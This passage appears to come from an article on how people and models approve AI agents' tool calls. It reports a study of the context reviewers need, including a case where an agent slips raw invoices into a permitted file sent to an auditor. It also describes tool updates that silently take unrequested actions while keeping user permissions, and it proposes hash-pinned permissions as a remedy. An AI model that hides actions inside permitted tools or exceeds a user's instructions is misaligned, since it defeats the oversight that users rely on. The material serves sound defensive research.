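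In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what a prompt should contain. They split 80 volunteers into four groups and had each person judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
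| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file. To catch this, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from, which the email tool's code doesn't show.

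When people saw more information, they made fewer bad approvals, but they also took longer and rejected slightly more harmless requests. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even so, a tool's name and a short description look like a poor basis for approval on their own. The study doesn't compare names with code, because nobody in it reviewed source code.

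### Permissions that outlast a change in the code

A reviewer who reads every line of a tool's code can still judge only the current version. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a "tool update gap", in which an agent program keeps trusting a tool after its code has changed. They tested seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all seven, a user's permission for a tool could remain in place after an update replaced the tool's code.

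The researchers wrote harmless tools, then updated them to do something the user hadn't requested, such as changing an unrelated file. The names, descriptions and schemas stayed the same. The updated tools carried out the extra action in 97.6% of tasks and completed the user's task in 95.9%. Because the action happened inside the tool, neither the model nor the user had any obvious sign of it. Some frameworks ask the user to confirm each call, but confirming a call doesn't check the code it will run.

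The tests used made-up secrets and the researchers' own tools, so they don't show how often real updates are malicious. The underlying flaw is that the permission belongs to the tool's name. Kan and colleagues recommend tying it to the exact code that somebody examined. The agent program can do this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's files and the libraries they depend on. If an update changes the hash, the tool needs approval again before it runs. A permission for the log search might look like this:

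```json
{ "tool": "search_logs",
  "code_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "may_read": ["/var/log/app"],
  "network": false }
```

The last two lines, the other part of the remedy, limit what the tool can reach while it runs. A hash can show that code has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. If a tired reviewer approved a bad update, the limits would still apply.

Blocking every update until someone reviews it delays fixes as well as attacks. An automated reviewer in the study rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates when it could read their source code, but did much worse when the code was hard to read. Another scanner rejected all packages with hard-to-read code, which blocked all three harmful ones in the test but also all 20 legitimate ones.

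Hashing also works only for code that the agent program can inspect, so the user can't hash the code behind `search_logs` if it runs on somebody else's MCP server. The company can still limit which data the agent sends there and what the server's access keys permit.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have had the same models and people judge a dangerous act both as raw code and as a named tool. The backup example would make a good test. One group could review the loop, another an accurately named `delete_all_old_backups`, and a third the same tool under a bland name like `free_disk_space`. All three versions would delete the same files, so any difference in the decisions would come from the presentation.

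The experiment would also need harmless versions of the requests, such as deleting one expired copy at the user's request. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some of the dangerous requests should come late in a long session, when people pay less attention, and the researchers should report results separately for people who can and can't read code.

Models and people may well need different information to judge a tool. A person who has already answered 50 approval prompts might do best with an accurate name and a sentence about the tool's effect, while a model can read the whole implementation every time. If the experiment confirmed this, the approval screen could show the user the name and effect while a separate model reviewed the code.
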